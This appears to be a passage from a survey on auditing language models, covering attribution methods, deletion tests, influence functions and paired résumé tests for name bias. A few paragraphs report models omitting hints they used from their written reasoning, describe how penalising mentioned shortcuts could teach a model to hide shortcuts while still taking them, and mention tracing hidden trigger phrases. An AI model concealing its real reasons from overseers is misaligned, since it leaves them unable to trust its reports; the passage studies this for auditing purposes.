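An attribution method ranks some token first even if the model has learned nothing. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, used this to look for biases in the methods themselves. They generated thousands of 20-token sequences, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on these sequences ten times each, from different random starting points. As expected, the models did no better than chance.

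Since no position carries information, the top-ranked token should appear equally often in all 20 places. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method departed from this even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the full stops and commas, the plain gradient's distance was 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients were much closer to even, at 0.11 and 0.16. On ModernBERT, however, they ranked full stops top more often than commas, while the plain gradient hardly did so. ModernBERT, the newer model, had less position bias than BERT in most of the comparisons, but more bias towards particular tokens.

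At least some of the six methods must add a bias of their own, because they didn't all favour the first token on the same network, as they should if the bias came only from the network. Some of the bias could still come from the models. A network might really be more sensitive to its first token, in which case an attribution that favours that token is correct.

Kamp and colleagues repeated the experiment with real English texts on subjects such as climate change and traffic. In each text, either all three sentences stated a cause and effect or none did, and both models told the two kinds of text apart almost perfectly. Every set of three sentences appeared in all six possible orders, so an attribution that followed the sentence with the strongest signal would put its top token in the first, middle and last sentence equally often. On BERT, the top token fell in the last sentence slightly too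 often, especially in texts without causal statements. These position biases were much smaller than on the random sequences, but the methods still chose different words. LIME on BERT mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken", whereas integrated gradients on ModernBERT also picked punctuation and topic words such as "temperature".

The results on random sequences give some support to trusting the majority when methods disagree. For every combination of dataset and model, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others' was also the furthest from an even spread. Agreement is weaker evidence, because related methods can share a fault. In the BERT tests of Bastings and colleagues, gradient times input and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline had the same low precision, while the plain gradient was right.

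The plain gradient therefore does very well in one study and comes out as the most biased method in the other. This is probably because a strong cue outweighs the method's own biases, while in the random sequences only those biases determine the ranking. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model uses a strong cue can't tell from the ranking whether it reflects a cue or the method's biases.

### Deletion tests and their flaws

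Most models have no planted cue, so researchers often judge an attribution by deleting words and running the model again. A comprehensiveness test removes the words that the attribution ranks highest. If they matter, the output should change a lot. A sufficiency test keeps only those words, and the output should change little.

Deleting the words that a method ranks highest from a résumé leaves unnatural text, like the altered copies that LIME and SHAP use, so the output may change even if those words didn't matter. These tests can also miss obvious faults. The models trained on the random sequences had learned nothing, and their outputs barely changed whichever token was deleted. Kamp and colleagues therefore found that both measures were close to zero for every method, which meant they didn't reveal the plain gradient's strong position bias.

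A second problem affects a newer version of the test, which uses the scores themselves instead of only their order. To measure sufficiency, the program treats each word's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the probability of keeping that word, and sets the embeddings of the words it drops to zero. Huang and Chan noticed that this favours methods with high average scores, because they keep more of the text. In their test on film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for integrated gradients. Random scoring came second of the eight methods, with 0.132 for sufficiency, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients.

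To correct this, Huang and Chan make every method keep the same expected share of words, π. They raise each score s_i to a power α, chosen so that

(1/m) × Σ s_i^α = π

where m is the number of words. This changes the average without changing the order. Suppose a method gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.5, and the target is 0.35. Squaring the scores gives 0.81, 0.49, 0.09 and 0.01, which have the right average. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

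With the correction, random scoring fell to last place for sufficiency on both models, averaged over five datasets, though no method was clearly the best. For comprehensiveness, the corrected ranking made less sense. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, had the highest average on both models, but random scoring still beat several established methods. On short film-review excerpts, it came first of nine for one model and second for the other.

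Either these attributions are hardly better than chance at ranking words in short texts, or the corrected test still can't detect a good ranking. Huang and Chan don't settle which is true, and they acknowledge that text with zeroed embeddings is still unlike natural text. Until someone does settle it, a good deletion score is much weaker evidence than finding a planted cue.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

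Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict the model's answers. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tried this with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the first of two tests, the students saw 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new ones. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. The model was wrong on half of the test items, so students couldn't do well just by knowing the correct answers. In the second test, students predicted the model's answers to edited inputs.

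On film reviews, the students were right 62.7% of the time before seeing explanations, and LIME added 1.0 percentage point. The margin of error was nearly ten points, so a moderate benefit is still possible. On a table of personal data used to predict income, LIME added 11.3 points to a starting accuracy of 70.7%, a statistically significant gain. The results probably differ because every person in the table is described by the same few features, so a weight on education also applies to the next person, while a weight on the word "superb" doesn't help with a review that doesn't contain it.

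The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. An explanation that combined several methods got some of the best ratings but did not clearly improve accuracy.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested explanations that GPT-4 wrote for its own answers. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question. Participants were right 61.4% of the time without the explanation and 63.4% with it. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

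People did best when the explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant used that comparison to infer how GPT-4 would judge police officers. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help modestly. For an auditor, though, two more correct predictions in a hundred would not justify a large increase in confidence, including confidence in some wrong predictions.

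Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask another language model to make the predictions. The results look better but may not carry over to people. In the same study, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15, but a model's predictions matched the human participants' only about 60% of the time.

In a larger experiment, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether explanations helped GPT-5-mini predict how three small open-weight models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of the explanations came from MExGen, the attribution framework for generated text. Giving GPT-5-mini the most important token changed its accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. Giving it the most important sentence added 10 to 17 points, and giving it the answering model's step-by-step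 reasoning added 18 to 24.

Much of that last gain was not specific to the model. Reasoning written by Llama improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18, so about three quarters of the benefit came from information about the passage and the question that would help anyone predict a competent model.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in text classification. On several datasets, a language model predicted more than 70% of a classifier's answers from the task description alone. It mostly solved the task itself and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed few of its predictions. Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. The highest-scoring "explanation" then revealed only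 which class each label stood for, with no information about how the classifier worked.

### The reasons a model gives for itself

The easiest way to get a local explanation is to ask a model why it gave an answer, or to read the reasoning it writes beforehand. This requires only the model's outputs, and unlike a list of scores, the explanation can state a rule. But the model produces the explanation the same way it produces any other text, by predicting likely tokens, so it may give a likely reason that isn't the one that determined the answer.

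A hint in the prompt works like a planted cue but requires no training. Experimenters ask a multiple-choice question with and without the hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the model switches to A when the hint is present, the hint affected the answer, and they can check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

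Training models to explain themselves better has had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) asked models to explain their unusual behaviour or mistakes, then gave the explanations to five other models, which predicted what the first would do if the prompt were different. Without this training, the models' explanations didn't improve the predictions, including those from a model with 397 billion weights. After training, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones. They were now specific and confident about what would change the answer, but often wrong. The trained models also did poorly on a test with hints.

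Training can also accidentally make written reasoning less informative. Suppose a developer tries to discourage shortcuts by penalising a model when its reasoning mentions them. The model could learn to stop mentioning shortcuts without taking fewer of them, and someone who judged it by its reasoning alone would think it had improved. An auditor therefore can't interpret a model's stated reasons without knowing whether its training rewarded or punished what it wrote.

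### Explanations as a guide to testing

The best argument for attributions is that an auditor can use them to decide what to test, even if some of them are wrong. Checking a suggestion takes a few runs of the model and may reveal a fault that random testing would have missed.

In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) measured how much this helps. Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should leave the answer the same, and counts a changed answer as a failure. Chen and Besenk tested four small classifiers on film reviews, news articles and reports from software projects. They used an attribution to pick out an important word. A separate language model then either replaced that word with a weaker one, such as "good" for "superb", or worked a distracting word into the text. Automatic filters discarded versions that read unnaturally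 or changed the meaning too much.

When Chen and Besenk simply deleted the top-ranked word from film reviews, one classifier changed its answer 17.6% of the time, but only 1.7% of the altered reviews both changed the answer and passed the filters. Human judges considered 74% of the language model's replacements valid, compared with 19% of the plain deletions.

Chen and Besenk report that their approach finds 2.30 times as many verified failures as simpler methods. Most of that gain comes from having a language model rewrite the text, and the rest comes from choosing words by attribution. When the language model replaced randomly chosen words, 3.91% of the altered texts were verified failures, compared with 4.63% when it replaced words chosen by attribution, an increase of less than a fifth. For inserted words, attribution made no reliable difference (2.76% against 2.67%).

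Some of these failures may be correct predictions. One of Chen and Besenk's examples of an acceptable change turns a review's "fresh perspective" into a "fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and a classifier that no longer labels the review positive could well be right.

Even so, the failures included specific faults that someone could investigate. One model stopped recognising reports of software errors when the word "bug" was missing, although the text plainly described an error. Another changed its classification of a headline about European stocks when the name of the news agency AFP was removed. An auditor could then add and remove agency names in a thousand headlines to measure how often this changes the classification.

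Occlusion was the most effective guide, beating both integrated gradients and an attention-based method. It needs only the model's outputs, so an auditor with black-box access could choose words in the same way.

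## Retraining experiments: do influence functions find the data that mattered?

Influence scores are easier to check in principle than input attributions, which are hard to check without a planted cue. A developer could retrain the model without some of its training texts and compare the result with the one predicted from the scores.

Retraining a language model once for every text removed takes too much computing time. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 270 small language models with 67 million weights each, which took about 5,700 hours on GPUs, the chips used for training. A typical run took 23 hours. At that rate, removing each of the corpus's 2.4 million sentences in turn would take one GPU more than 6,000 years. Experimenters therefore remove texts in groups. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit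 Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, each retrained on a different half of the data, and tests how well influence scores predict each copy's loss.

### Why influence scores and retraining can disagree

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts:

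- Influence functions describe a shift away from the finished weights, while retraining starts again from random ones.
- Damping, the small positive number added to the curvature, acts as a penalty for moving far from the finished weights.
- Developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining only reflects extra training.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
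- Programs only approximate the product with the inverse Hessian.

The first three dominated in every task that Bae and colleagues tried, from regression to language modelling. The last two were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate fairly accurately how the finished model would respond to a small adjustment, not how retraining would change it. This estimate is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. But a developer who wants to know whether a fault would have appeared without a certain text needs to know the effect of retraining without it.

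The result of retraining also depends on the random starting weights. Suppose a model adds two weights together, and training determines only their sum. The best sum is 4 for the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and 2 without the 10. Training shifts both weights equally, so from a start of (0, 0) the model reaches (2, 2) with the full data and (1, 1) without the 10. From a start of (3, 0), it reaches (3.5, 0.5) with the full data and (2.5, −0.5) without the 10. Removing the 10 therefore lowers the first weight by 1 from either start. But if we train on the full data from (0, 0) and retrain without the 10 from (3, 0), the first weight rises from 2 to 2.5, and we might wrongly conclude that the 10 had lowered it.

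Careful experiments therefore use the same starting weights and the same order of texts in both runs. This removes much of the noise, but the result may not hold for other starting weights. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution should predict how the data change the whole distribution of models that training could produce. They find examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average.

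Scores for individual texts can also miss the effect of a group. If a hundred texts teach the screener the same penalty for employment gaps, removing one changes almost nothing because 99 remain. A perfectly accurate score for each text would therefore be close to zero, although the texts together cause the entire penalty.

### Taking a grammatical rule or a fact out of the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether attribution methods give high scores to texts that contain what the model learned. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each property, such as a grammatical rule, they removed the sentences that contained it and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences were presumably responsible for the first model's correct answers,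 so a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and a model passed if it gave the correct one a higher probability. Removing the relevant sentences worked well for three of the four phenomena. With 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy on reflexives such as "himself" fell from 75.0% to 49.9%, the level of chance. For sentences with "there are", the second model still did better than chance, perhaps because the filter missed some examples.

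Sindlinger and colleagues then scored a sample of 5 million training sentences by subtracting each sentence's influence on the incorrect version from its influence on the correct one. This should cancel out whatever the two versions have in common. Precision is the share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the property. The table gives the best precision of three influence methods and shows how BM25 compared. BM25 is a standard keyword-search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight.

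| Property | Correct and incorrect example | Best precision of influence functions | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | At most 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | At most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
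| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed texts | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | As above | 26% | Lower |

BM25's perfect score on reflexives is less impressive than it looks, because the two sentences differ in one word and subtracting their keyword scores leaves a search for "himself". The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts, because "Paris" appears in both versions and cancels out, which leaves a search for "France". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked texts by the correct sentence alone, BM25 did much better on facts.

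Sindlinger and colleagues cite two earlier studies on tracing facts to training data. Chang and colleagues found that BM25, a keyword search method, was better than their own TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a fact. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

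An auditor will often have an answer to explain but no matching incorrect version to compare it with. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there", question word order and facts, but the comparison was essential for reflexives and words that need a negative.

Facts were also much harder to remove than grammar. The Wikipedia model knew about 660 of 3,221 facts whose two entities, such as Paris and France, appeared together in at least ten sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both entities and, for less common entities, also those that mentioned only one. The second model lost 261 facts but gained others, so its accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points. Some gains came without any learning, for instance because "Warsaw" was gone from the data and no longer competed with "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

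Among the top ten sentences for the Wikipedia facts, 66% mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. The experiment can't establish whether the 66% are errors. Many of the removed sentences also mentioned only one entity, so the second model may have lost some facts because those sentences were missing. The full model may have guessed such facts from general association, as Chang and colleagues suspected their model did. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," and this does look like a fault of the method. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute it to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single mention in a very short text too much weight.

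In the grammar tests, most of the influential sentences that lacked the property were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". K-FAC gave the best results on grammar and TrackStar gave the best on facts, while gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest. These results come from one training run for each combination of model and amount of data, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

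### Removing the sentences that the scores select

Retraining a model without the influential sentences is a better test of whether they mattered than judging whether they look relevant. Dai and colleagues did this for 15 grammatical phenomena. They set aside the sentences that directly showed a phenomenon and ranked the others by influence. They removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same starting weights with the same order of texts. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

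Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more in all 15 phenomena and for all five sets of starting weights. On test pairs not used in the ranking, the extra loss of accuracy ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing those of another phenomenon.

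Removing the top 60,000 sentences by BM25 did less harm, as did removing 60,000 sentences that directly showed the phenomenon, in the five cases where the corpus had that many. Keyword search can therefore be better at finding texts that display a property but worse at finding the texts a model learned it from. This weakens BM25 as a yardstick for influence functions. It also means a list of influential texts can be sound even if few of them mention the behaviour.

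Accuracy generally fell most on phenomena that the models had barely learned, including one on which they scored only 31% before any data was removed. In such cases, the removal may have shifted a shallow preference about the wording of the test sentences. Dai and colleagues also point out that their experiment confirms that the scores can select important groups, but does not show that a score predicts how much accuracy will fall.

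### An earlier failure on fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had reached a much more negative conclusion in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and Mistral models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. They then checked whether the training example that influence functions ranked highest for a harmful answer was one of the harmful ones.

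When half of the training examples were harmful, three gradient-based methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time on Llama. When only 8% were harmful, they were right 0.1% to 7.3% of the time on Llama, no better than picking at random, and 10% to 21% of the time on Mistral. A simpler method, which compares the model's activations on the training example and on the query, was right at least 96% of the time on both models. The gradient-based methods also did poorly at finding the examples behind a hidden trigger phrase when the training data contained several triggers.

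Li and colleagues propose three causes. First, damping outweighs the Hessian. They trained only a small set of added weights, and they argue that the Hessian then has so few curved directions that its damped inverse scales all directions almost equally, so the score is little more than gradient similarity. Second, it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the scores were unstable across stages of training. Third, changes in the weights don't correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama on harmful examples moved the weights the same distance as fine-tuning it on harmless ones, but the model complied with 91% of harmful requests after the first and 0.5% after the second.

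The third argument is weak. An influence score multiplies the shift in the weights by the gradient of the query, so it depends on the shift's direction as well as its length, and two shifts of equal length can have opposite effects on an answer. The other two causes fit better with other work. Bae and colleagues had already identified unfinished training as a main source of disagreement, and gradient similarity did poorly in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, which suggests that a good estimate of curvature matters. If so, part of the failure comes from the approximations and could be fixed.

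Li and colleagues mostly assumed in their tests that the examples most similar to the query were the most influential, which favours methods that measure similarity. They also ran one check by retraining on small sets of examples that each method had selected. The sets chosen by comparing activations gave better models on two of the three tasks.

Their general conclusion that influence functions perform poorly on language models has not held up, given Dai and colleagues' retraining results. But the experiment did not cover a handful of bad examples in a fine-tuning set, which an auditor would often care about.

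### Deleting, upweighting or rewriting the same examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, found a further difficulty with fine-tuned models. They studied whether four open-weight models, with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, decline to answer questions with no known answer. They used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples estimated to encourage this behaviour most and the 2.5% estimated to discourage it most. They then retrained the models after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting the responses while keeping the instructions.

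Influence scores are meant to predict the effects of deleting or doubling examples, but these effects were weak and unstable, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses worked much better. Models declined more often when the new responses declined to answer and less often when the new responses answered, and the effects were larger than for randomly chosen examples. Rewriting was effective on examples from both ends of the ranking. The scores apparently identified examples relevant to the behaviour, but were unreliable about whether each one encouraged or discouraged it.

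The pattern was similar for refusing harmful requests. On the safety test HarmBench, the unmodified 7-billion-weight model scored 0.841. Deleting the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal lowered this to 0.825, while deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the selected examples to show compliance lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random ones. On another test, however, rewriting random examples resulted in almost the same score (0.346) as rewriting selected ones (0.334). Rewriting examples in the safe direction made the model refuse more harmless requests.

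Dai and colleagues also removed 2.5% of their data and got clear results. A likely reason for the difference is that their models were trained only on one small corpus. A fine-tuned model was first trained on a vast amount of text, which may have taught it to decline or refuse before fine-tuning on any of the deleted examples.

### Following the training run

Some methods, like unrolled differentiation, follow the training run step by step, so they don't have to assume it reached a minimum. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) argues for this approach on the grounds that ordinary influence functions use only the final model and can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

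In a model with a single weight, leaving a text out of one training step shifts the weight by the learning rate (which scales each step) times the text's gradient. Each later step multiplies the shift by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, ten more steps leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original shift. Multiplying the remaining shift by the query's gradient gives the predicted change in the query's loss.

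*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such predictions with the true effects, measured by leaving an example out of one step and rerunning the rest of the training. It found that existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, as the formula above does, whereas developers nearly always use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's step separately. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with 1 billion weights.

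Those figures are for the lowest learning rates tested. At the highest rate, the corrected method reached only 0.28 on Llama, because each step adds an error that grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate. The predictions are therefore most reliable for examples near the end of a short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate.

### Scoring influence on a concept

Part of the trouble may lie in the query. The loss on one answer depends on every word in it, so the scores reward texts that resemble the answer in ways the auditor doesn't care about. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss with a measure of how strongly a concept is active inside the model. They represent the concept by a direction v among the activations a of one layer, found for example by training a probe. The measure is f(q) = v · a(q), and the score of a training text z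 is

∇f(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This has the same form as the usual influence score, with the gradient of the concept in place of the gradient of the query's loss.

In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions identified training texts about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. When the influence functions used a direction for "evil", the top texts were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

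Kowal and colleagues checked the scores by retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each made up of half harmless examples and half bad ones, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Another language model rated how "evil" the answers were from 0 to 100. Retraining without the top-ranked examples lowered the rating substantially, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the worst 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on all of them.

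Ordinary influence functions also picked out many of the right examples here, despite Li and colleagues' negative results. But half of each dataset was bad, and the methods in Li and colleagues' study also succeeded at that proportion. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict their finding that influence functions fail when bad examples are rare.

Vector Filter, a much faster version, scores a text by v · a(z) alone, without gradients or a Hessian. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161. On a dataset of mathematical mistakes, which have little obvious connection with evil, it sometimes failed completely to find the bad examples. It did best on a collection of real conversations, of which 2% to 3% were toxic. Training on all of them raised a model's evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3, while training on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest raised it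 only to 0.8, with no loss in ability to follow instructions. Some of this difference may come from using less data, since the rating rose with the amount of training.

Both versions require an auditor to name the concept in advance and find a direction that represents it. For the screener, the auditor would already have to suspect that it penalises employment gaps.

### What an auditor can infer from the list

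Suppose the screener's developer gives an auditor the fifty texts with the most influence on that penalty. One is a recruiter's blog post about "unexplained gaps", and most of the others are ordinary career histories. The auditor can reasonably infer that texts like these are more likely than random ones to have shaped the behaviour. The career histories deserve as much attention as the blog post, because influential texts often lack the property they help the model learn.

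The list does not show that the blog post caused the penalty, or that deleting all fifty texts would remove it. A text missing from the list may still have contributed, since it may be one of many that teach the model the same thing. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistakes about which texts mattered could lead to unwarranted blame, or to unfair payments where authors are paid for their influence on a model.

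The list also depends on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. The researchers tested how well one method's scores predict which of two texts another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half of the time. Only pairs of methods of the same type consistently exceeded 75%. Across types, only pairs of a shared-word method and a text-embedding method exceeded 65%. Two competent auditors could give the developer quite different lists, and the comparison doesn't show which type of method is right.

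If the penalty came from fine-tuning, the developer can test the list by retraining the model. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* describes a suitable procedure, which retrains from the pretrained weights without the top 50 examples, then without the top 100, and so on up to 300. Removing equal numbers of random examples, with several random seeds, shows how much change to expect by chance. The developer would then run each version of the screener on résumés with and without a gap. If the penalty shrinks no more than it does after random removals, the evidence that the listed texts caused it is weak, though they could still be among many texts that have the same effect.

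## Paired tests of deployed models: what input-output audits have found

Retraining needs the developer's cooperation and only helps explain where a fault came from. A regulator usually wants to know first whether the fault exists, and a paired test can check this without the developer's help.

### Building a paired test

Systematic behavioural testing of language software goes back to CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh published in 2020. It borrows from software engineering, where testers list what a program should do and check each item without reading the code. A CheckList user lists abilities that a model should have, such as handling negation, and writes many short inputs to test each one. Some tests have a known right answer. Others, called invariance tests, use metamorphic testing, for example by changing a person's name and checking that the answer stays the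 same.

Labour economists had already run tests of this kind on employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively White or distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan report in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) that the résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters found a gap of 1.6 points across about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies.

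Economists auditing employers compare averages over similar résumés, because an employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names. A language model normally keeps no memory between separate requests, so an auditor can submit the same résumé twice and change only the name.

Gao and colleagues ran paired tests on 14 models. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four candidates for each, with a school, a degree, grades and earlier jobs. Each candidate appeared once under a distinctively White name and once under a distinctively Black one, which made 24,024 pairs. The researchers used the same instruction in every request, asking the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, to zero so that each model would give its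 most probable answer.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, was the oldest model in the panel. In 22,628 pairs it gave both versions of the candidate the same answer, and these pairs cancel out. In 953 pairs (b) it accepted only the White-coded name, and in 443 pairs (c) only the Black-coded name. With n pairs in total,

gap = (b − c) / n = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

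If names made no difference, each of the 1,396 disagreeing pairs would be like a coin toss. We would expect 698 to go each way, with a standard deviation of about 19. The observed 953 is nearly 14 standard deviations above that. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, turns this comparison into a single number:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

This is roughly the square of the number of standard deviations. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only one time in 20.

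The standard error of the gap is about √(b + c) / n, or 0.16 points. With two unrelated groups of 24,024 résumés, it would have been about 0.26 points, because differences between candidates would no longer cancel out. An unpaired audit would need nearly three times as many résumés to match the paired audit's precision.

The four pairs for one advertisement share a job description, so they aren't fully independent. To account for this, Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 advertisements at random from their own list, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. This interval reflects chance variation in which advertisements they used but not in which names they used, because an unusual response to one name would affect every redrawn sample.

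Gao and colleagues point out that the 2.12-point gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap found among human employers. But a gap in percentage points is hard to interpret without the overall rate. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91% of candidates, so White-coded names got only about 2% more callbacks than Black-coded ones, compared with 50% more in the 2004 experiment. The gap looks much larger when measured by rejections, because the model turned down Black-coded names about a quarter more often than White-coded ones.

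### Thirteen later models

Of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names and four showed no significant gap. Seven of those nine results remain significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for testing 14 models. The table shows a selection of results; a positive gap means that White-coded names did better.

| Model | Released | Yes to White-coded name only | Yes to Black-coded name only | Gap in points |
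|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 428 | 467 | −0.16 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models tested, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap.

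Gao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for good behaviour first reversed the bias models had learned from their training texts, then moved them towards neutrality. The results fit this explanation but don't test it. The models also differ in size, training data and maker, and only one dates from 2023. Two Llama models released four months apart differ by almost three points. An auditor could test the explanation by running the same pairs on one open-weight model before and after its fine-tuning.

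A small gap can also hide effects of names on individual decisions. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7%, twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its gap is close to zero because the disagreements went almost equally in both directions. Some names may have helped for some jobs and hurt for others. Or the model might have changed its answer just as often if the auditor had sent the same name twice, since a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Repeating some requests unchanged would distinguish these explanations.

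### Thirty-six comparisons without a significant result

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, studied whether an audit's result depends on how the auditor asks the question. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, Lukk had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage.

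In each of three fields, Vohra and Ravikiran combined 12 profiles with 40 names, five names for each combination of four races and two sexes. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four. There were 36 comparisons, one each for Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in every field and format. After 40,726 requests, none was significant once Vohra and Ravikiran corrected for the number of comparisons.

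What this null result means depends on how small an effect the test could have detected. A result is significant at the usual level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar 80% of the time, the true effect must be a further 0.84 standard errors away. This gives a detection floor, the smallest effect that a test will probably find:

detection floor = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

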